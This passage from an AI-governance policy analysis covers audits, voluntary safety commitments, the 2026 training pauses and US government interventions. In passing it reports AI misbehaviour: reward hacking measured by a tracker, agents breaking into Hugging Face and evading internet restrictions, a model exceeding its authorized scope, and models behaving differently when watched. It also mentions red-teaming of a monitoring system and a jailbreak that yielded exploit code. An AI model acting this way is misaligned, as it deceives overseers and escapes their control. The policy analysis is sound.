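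In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the process is good enough. The reviewer might find that the questions cover only textbook facts, or that a limit of 20 is arbitrary. This work requires expertise in biology as well as AI, and experts may disagree. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this kind of review for two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report in October and November 2026.

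A safety evaluation examines the model and its safeguards directly. The evaluators would write their own questions, try to trick the model into answering them, and check whether monitoring software noticed. In October, METR described how one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, which a compliance audit could have missed while correctly reporting that the system was running.

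Even a good safety evaluation can miss a danger, partly because testing methods may not keep pace with new models. If evaluators find no weakness, the model may be safe, or they may have needed more time to find one.

The annual audits in Google's plan would start as compliance audits and might later cover standards and the models themselves. The FRONTIER Act gives the compliance audit to one outside party and the adequacy review to another. Under the White House accord, auditors check whether controls work "as intended", which is close to a compliance audit. Compliance audits are a reasonable place to start because auditors can do them now, but calling a model "independently audited" after one would mislead anyone who took that to mean the model was safe.

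### State audit laws

State legislators have tried different ways of regulating audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo outside audits. OpenAI has named the law, along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as a foundation for federal legislation.

California's SB 813 would instead reward developers that pass voluntary verification. In the version Thomas described in April, while the bill was still pending, a state commission would license "independent verification organizations", and developers whose work passed their checks would receive some protection in lawsuits. Thomas objects that a voluntary scheme cannot stop a race, because the developers most willing to cut corners need not join. The protection could also lead developers to choose whichever verifier was easiest to satisfy, unless the commission was willing to withdraw that verifier's licence.

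AB 1405, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in the California Assembly in 2025, focuses on auditors. As proposed, it would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and allow people to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. A register would make it harder for a discredited auditor to find new clients unnoticed, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

| | Who has the main duty | Is an audit compulsory? | Main weakness |
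|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Yes | Requiring an audit does not by itself make the auditor independent |
| California SB 813 (April 2026 version) | Verification organization | No | Careless developers can stay out |
| California AB 1405 (as proposed) | Auditor | No | Developers need not hire an auditor |

These approaches would work better together. A state that required audits, licensed the auditors and investigated complaints would fill most of the gaps each bill leaves by itself. But the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers outside auditing, so it could prevent states from building such a system.

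### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An honest auditor can still have reasons to go easy on a client. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord requires independent assessments without defining independence or who is qualified to make them. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or exclude the most serious risks from the audit. Desai runs a company that sells audits, so stricter professional standards might bring it business, but her examples are realistic.

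The main problem that Anthropic's proposal for random assignment would solve is the usual conflict of interest, in which a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator. If a developer pays an evaluator $5 million a year and can choose a different one next year, a harsh report may cost the evaluator $5 million. If an agency instead picks one of four qualified evaluators at random each year and pays it from a common fund, this year's evaluator has a one in four chance of getting the job again, whatever it writes.

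Pollution auditing provides good evidence for this approach. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

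The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much random assignment would achieve alone. Rechecking may have been essential, and an estimate of catastrophic risk is harder to recheck than a smoke measurement. Random assignment also works only if there are enough qualified evaluators. If three organizations did all the evaluations for a dozen developers, they might avoid offending the industry as a whole, and their staff might still hope for jobs at the companies they evaluated.

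### Access and embedded evaluators

The developer also controls most of the evidence. In 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave it an unredacted internal review and sample data from earlier tests, far more access than an outsider would normally get. METR still had to rely on Anthropic for facts it could not check, and it asked the company to confirm certain assumptions on which its assessment depended.

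Google's proposal would give auditors "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as the model cards in which developers describe their models. Google argues that this would make audits consistent and protect trade secrets. But an auditor who sees only those documents cannot easily discover what the company left out.

Embedded evaluators would have much wider access. In September, Amodei proposed that outside teams work inside developers with "employee-like access". Anthropic committed to carrying out the proposal, and OpenAI pledged to match it. The teams could follow a training run as it happened, question engineers and notice when managers overruled a safety concern. Such access would be especially useful for dangers that arise before release, like the Hugging Face break-in.

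People who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's assumptions. Bank regulators face this problem with examiners who work inside large banks, and one remedy is to rotate examiners regularly. Rotation would be disruptive in AI, since a new evaluator would need time to learn a complicated system, but an agency could reduce the disruption by replacing one team member at a time.

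### Who controls publication

A thorough audit gives outsiders little protection if the company can suppress it. Under Google's plan, auditors would send their final reports confidentially to FARO after the company had a chance to respond to the findings and offer a plan to fix the problems. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full description of a model's weakness could help criminals exploit it. But the public would not learn how often auditors found problems, and FARO might not either if companies fixed faults and auditors then left them out of their final reports.

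A column in Financial Express suggests letting the developer correct factual errors and identify details that would be dangerous to publish, while the evaluator controls the conclusions. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to remove, and the public version would explain each removal and record any serious disagreement. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its questions in the 2025 review, so readers had to take part of METR's reasoning on trust. Under the column's proposal, they would at least learn why the answers were missing.

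Publicizing a fault may embarrass a company into correcting it, but someone also needs the power to require the correction. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she lists include agreed ways to measure danger, a duty to repair faults and clear responsibility for repairing them. In a system like FINRA's, an industry body could order the repair and suspend the model if the developer refused, and the supervisor could step in if the industry body did nothing.

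## Do voluntary safety commitments hold?

Self-regulation protects the public only if companies keep promises that nobody can force them to keep. AI developers have been making such promises since 2023, so there is now some evidence of how well they keep them. A company can break a promise outright, interpret it so narrowly that it no longer applies, or rewrite it before it becomes burdensome. People who relied on the promise may lose the same protection in each case.

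### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protecting model weights from theft, and publicly reporting their models' limitations. The White House set no penalty for breaking a commitment and assigned nobody to check compliance.

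*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) checks whether companies kept the eight commitments by dividing them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the red-teaming commitment became three indicators: whether a company tested its models internally, whether it brought in outside experts, and whether the tests covered every kind of risk on the White House's list.

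The researchers then searched for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, research papers and model documentation. They did not use leaks or press reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the commitment required, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

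On average, the companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
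| Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half of the companies did not make models of this kind and received full marks anyway |
| Report publicly on models and their risks | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
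| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Help solve society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper is inconsistent about the lowest score. One of its tables gives Palantir full marks for protecting model weights, which would raise the average to 23%, but the text lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero.

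The low score for protecting weights may also reflect secrecy more than weak security. The companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company with excellent protection against theft could still score zero because it did not want to reveal its defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company using public documents, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

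The method was generous in other ways. Eight companies each received four points for marking audio and images that their models could not produce. Excluding those 32 points, the companies satisfied about half of the remaining indicators. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

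The public reporting score is the fairest test, because a company that promised to publish something and did not has broken its promise. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. This suggests that companies most reliably keep promises to do what they would want to do anyway.

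It is also unclear whether the commitments changed anything, because there are no scores from before July 2023 for comparison. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten, and the companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

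Some of the promises were too vague to test properly. For instance, the companies agreed to work on "protecting children" without saying what would count as success. The researchers recommend precise commitments tailored to each company's role, and regular public reports on what each company has done. The White House accord of September 2026 only partly follows this advice, because it sets deadlines but does not require public reports. All six of its signatories except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments.

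### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a newer rating that covers a wider range of safety practices. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, tests of models and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

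| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D |
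| Mistral | F | F | F | F | Not graded |

"Existential safety" refers to a company's preparations for extreme risks from systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved its overall grade, while the grades of four fell. Small changes may not mean much, because the institute added two indicators and a new expert joined the panel.

The institute's panel graded companies against the experts' standards of good practice, while the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues judged them against their own promises. A company could therefore fully keep a weak promise and still get an F from the panel. Both methods depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute concedes that it had to assume their official reports were truthful.

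The choice of judges also affects the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long favoured aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Experts who worry less about catastrophe might have graded the companies more generously, especially on existential safety. Mistral objects that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The grades are useful for comparing companies, but an F depends on how much protection the panel thinks is necessary.

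The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This finding depends less on the panel's standards than others do because it concerns changes to published documents.

Outsiders can test models directly instead of relying on company documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time, although the two developers have the same overall grade from the institute.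 However, Google's newer Gemini 4 models best resisted malicious instructions hidden in the content they processed. A company's procedures are evidently an unreliable guide to how a given model behaves. But tests like these cannot show whether a company followed its own rules before releasing a model.

### How companies read their own rules

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for cases in which companies may have broken their safety frameworks. Gallagher, writing for the group, describes one such case at xAI, which had set a 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf, as coding models often do.

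OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, though two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the original wording was clear. OpenAI also argued that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

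That same month, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspected that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. That is an inference, and Google may have done all the tests it should have, but the public had no way to check.

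In all three disputes, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what the voluntary rule meant and whether it applied, and no independent body could review that decision before the release. These cases don't show how often companies keep their commitments, because a watchdog looks for failures.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", which required stricter safeguards as models' capabilities became more dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original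 text, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports with outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April and May.

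In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It was more direct with Business Insider, blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make commitments by itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the two-developer game described earlier, this is the position of a careful developer whose rival rushes.

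Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less familiar reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic might have to stop work while its rivals continued, so the people interpreting the test had a strong reason to find that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

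He makes a good argument against a strict penalty that a company imposes on itself, since the company also decides whether the penalty is due. But Anthropic could have reduced the pressure by letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Instead, it removed the automatic consequence, which made honest testing easier but also removed the protection that the tests were supposed to trigger.

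Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. An Anthropic employee defends the company in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explaining that the policy always allowed revision and included a specific warning that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

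The employee is right about what the policy allowed, but the exception made the promise much weaker than it sounded. A pause hurts a company most when its competitors keep going, and the policy let Anthropic withdraw its promise in that situation. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate rules that reduced their returns.

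California's SB 53 did not prevent this change. According to Gallagher, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to comply with it, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Because California can penalize a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, companies have a reason to promise less in that framework. Penalties for broken promises may therefore do little unless the law also sets what companies have to promise.

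### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped work several times in the second half of 2026, though no safety statute required it. The most expensive pauses affected reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused this training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

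Anthropic took similar steps that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI went further and announced that it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

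These decisions are evidence for self-regulation. OpenAI followed its framework and held back work on its most valuable product while it strengthened its safeguards. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is especially good evidence, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and acted before the public could use the model. An outside regulator might not have known about the fault.

The timing weakens the evidence. OpenAI's August pause came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and its September pause came after another agent had got around a restriction on internet access. Anthropic announced its pause a month after disclosing that its models had breached outside organizations during tests. Even the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra followed a summer of embarrassing incidents. Stopping after an accident is better than carrying on, but a safety framework is meant to make companies stop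 beforehand, and the earlier safeguards had not prevented these incidents.

The companies also faced outside pressure. The government had restricted models from both earlier in the year, and Congress was considering new laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If this is right, OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was less voluntary than it looked, because the government might have objected to the release anyway.

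Competition may also have mattered less than usual. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the same summer, so each gave the other less of an advantage than if it had stopped alone. The pauses were short, too. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. By early December it had replaced the shelved model with GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. The new model's low rate of reward hacking on Gray Swan's tracker is consistent with OpenAI having used the time well, though reward hacking is a different fault from exceeding an authorized scope.

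Anthropic's written commitments don't easily explain its pause, because six months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause. Supporters of flexibility could argue this proves the promise was unnecessary. But it also means outsiders can't use a company's policy to predict when it will stop. If management decides case by case, the public is relying on the judgement of whoever is in charge.

Companies have sometimes kept safety commitments that lost them business, even when no accident had pushed them to. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic gave up its general ban but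 kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

The companies seem reluctant to promise a longer pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option to slow or stop frontier development, but according to the institute, they would do so only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. This condition is understandable given the competition between developers, but it implies that voluntary restraint by individual companies is unlikely to be enough when a pause would have to last for months.

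### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

AI's history is too short to show how voluntary rules perform over a decade, but the chemical industry has a longer record with them. In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. It required the association's members to commit to common principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents.

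In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the programme improved faster than other companies. They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic emissions that federal law requires plants to file. Because large plants pollute more than small ones and some kinds of chemical production are dirtier than others, they compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected for its size and industry.

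King and Lenox found that members tended to pollute more than comparable companies to begin with, and improved more slowly than non-members after the programme started. They attribute this to the programme's lack of explicit penalties for members that ignored its codes. A polluting company could join, benefit from the programme's good name and leave the expensive work to others.

The study is strong evidence against assuming that an industry will improve because its members have signed a code and fear for their shared reputation. It does not prove that Responsible Care made pollution worse, because the companies that joined differed from those that stayed out, and their plants may have been harder to clean up. The programme also covered more than emissions, so it might have reduced accidents without reducing routine pollution.

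King and Lenox also had an advantage over anyone who studies AI companies, because the law required members and non-members to report the same kind of information every year. They could therefore measure change and compare the two groups. Wang and colleagues had a single set of scores based on documents each company chose to publish. Claims about self-regulation would be much easier to check if the law required developers to report a few standard facts, such as which safety tests they ran before each release.

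### When companies keep their promises

Fear for a shared reputation does not seem to be enough to make companies keep voluntary safety commitments. Chemical companies and nuclear operators each started a safety programme after a disaster that harmed their whole industry. The nuclear programme, INPO, is generally considered more successful, but a federal regulator supported it and its members did not compete much. The chemical programme, Responsible Care, relied much more on goodwill, and AI developers are closer to the position of the chemical companies.

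Sanctions probably help, but only if someone other than the company judges whether it has broken the rule, and the rule has some minimum content. Anthropic's pause was a severe penalty on paper, and by Karnofsky's account that severity put pressure on the company's own testing. California's penalties are real, but a company can reduce its exposure to them by promising less.

The best evidence concerns outside verification. In the Gujarat experiment, plants randomly assigned a more independent auditor polluted less. Random assignment makes this result more convincing than a comparison between industries. But the state regulator could already punish plants that broke the limits, so the experiment shows that better verification can improve compliance with a legal rule, not with a voluntary promise that has no legal force.

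Together, these cases are a good reason not to rely on promises that nobody checks or enforces, especially when keeping them would be expensive. They are much weaker evidence about which condition matters most, because there are only a few cases and they differ in many ways at once. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and has the same difficulty. Voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design of the six, but they also apply to some of the most capable systems, so it is unclear how far their problems come from the design and how far from the difficulty of overseeing such systems at all. Nobody can yet compare voluntary commitments with binding rules for frontier AI over several years, because the first such rules became enforceable only in 2026.

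## Can a regulator know enough, act in time and stay independent?

If voluntary promises are unreliable, the alternative is a public body with the power to enforce rules. Opponents doubt that such a body would do better, arguing that officials understand AI too poorly to judge it, that laws take too long to write, and that the industry tends to end up controlling its regulator.

### What public evaluators can see

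A public evaluator sees much less of a model than its developer does. It usually gets a nearly finished model shortly before release, and only because the developer agreed. Neither the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) nor CAISI, its American counterpart, has a legal right to test models. CAISI relies on agreements with five developers, which CSIS lists as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

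AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year, a third of it from a temporary loan. It estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million, and that carrying out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan would cost $84 million.

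CAISI's annual budget of $15 million would pay for roughly 43 technical employees at about $350,000 a year each, on IFP's figures, with nothing left for computing. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes an automated search for ways around that model's safeguards that used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. At an assumed $2 an hour, the search would have cost about $1.4 million, or almost a tenth of CAISI's budget, for one kind of test on one family of models.

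The difference in resources may affect what the evaluators find. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI discovered but none that CAISI discovered. This is only weak evidence that CAISI found less, because much of its work concerns national security and it could have reported its findings privately.

A public evaluator has some advantages over a developer. It can compare models from rival companies, which rarely show one another their unreleased work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. Experts took ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. Governments also have classified information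 that companies lack. Under President Trump's June 2026 executive order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models need special attention.

A regulator doesn't need to know as much as a developer. A tax inspector knows less about a business than its accountant does, but can still demand records and recognize a suspicious answer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has staff who could recognize a suspicious answer from an AI developer, but it cannot demand records.

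The public can also see less of CAISI's work. According to Transformer, the administration in June stopped it from publishing its model assessments. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the ban may have begun after that or allowed some reports on foreign models. An evaluator that cannot publish its findings can do little to correct companies' claims about themselves.

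### Whether testing methods keep pace

More staff would not help much if the tests were becoming less reliable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

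OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. In one of its internal tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor and that it had begun to recognize when someone was watching it. The lower rate is less reassuring because Astra may behave differently outside the test.

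Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that no one can anticipate new problems from such samples. Both methods are useful, because tests before release can explore dangers that have not yet occurred, and samples from ordinary use can show whether those tests were realistic. A regulator would need continuing access to a model after release to collect those samples.

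None of this gives developers an advantage in principle, because they rely on much the same tests. If nobody can measure a model's dangers well, a company's assurance that its model is safe is as doubtful as a regulator's approval. In practice, however, developers can already observe their models in use, while regulators would need a law or an agreement to do so.

### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when OpenAI's best public model was GPT-3. The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later, when OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI released a major model about every six weeks that summer: Anthropic's Fable 5 on 9 June, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra from 3 September.

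The original proposal also contained no duties for developers of general-purpose models, the technology that now causes most concern. It sorted AI systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or policing. Legislators added duties for these developers after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The last two years before enforcement were a deliberate delay to give companies and officials time to prepare.

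Legislators do not need a new law for every model, so comparing the pace of lawmaking with the pace of model releases exaggerates the problem. A duty to assess and reduce serious risks can apply to a model that nobody had imagined when the law passed. Technical details in the law, especially thresholds based on computing power, become outdated much faster. Legislators can let an agency update these details, but that gives unelected officials more discretion.

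An agency may also have to decide within days whether a model is too dangerous. American officials tried to do this twice in June 2026.

### The American interventions of 2026

In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. The order states that nothing in that part of it authorizes mandatory licensing, under which developers would need permission to release models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an order that took two of the most capable models off the market.

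Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it cut off access for everyone.

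Officials restricted OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, by asking.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of intervention | Order from the Commerce Department | Request from the administration |
| Legal basis | Two export-control provisions | None claimed |
| Effect | Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide | OpenAI limited access to a small group of partners known to the government |
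| Duration | 12 to 30 June, with Fable 5 back on 1 July | 26 June to 9 July |
| Outcome | Stronger safeguards for Fable 5 and a promise of closer cooperation | Public release after CAISI's tests and meetings with officials |

The legal basis for the Anthropic order was doubtful. Commerce relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Commerce applied it to foreigners everywhere. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had taken the view in three earlier opinions that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote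 access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

The government could argue that access to a model is almost as good as possessing it, because a foreign company can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak. Under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program does not count as an export, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

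It is also unclear how much danger the order prevented. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, criminals could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The company has an interest in this conclusion, and outsiders cannot check it against a published CAISI report.

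CAISI seems to have had little say in the original decision. Transformer reported that CAISI had apparently tested the model a few days earlier, but that the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. The government already employed people who could assess the evidence, but nobody was required to listen to them.

The OpenAI case was less disruptive and harder to challenge. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". If there was no decision, a customer who lost access had nothing to appeal. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

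Both interventions are evidence that governments can act in time. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released its models. But Commerce acted without a clear standard, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company also called for such decisions to follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's experience is a good argument for writing that process into law before the next emergency. A law might not have stopped the president's advisers from overruling the experts, but it could have made them give reasons that a court could review.

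### How an industry can capture its regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the industry, or its largest firms, at the public's expense. In the classic explanation, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Politicians can offer companies subsidies and protection from competitors in return for money and votes.

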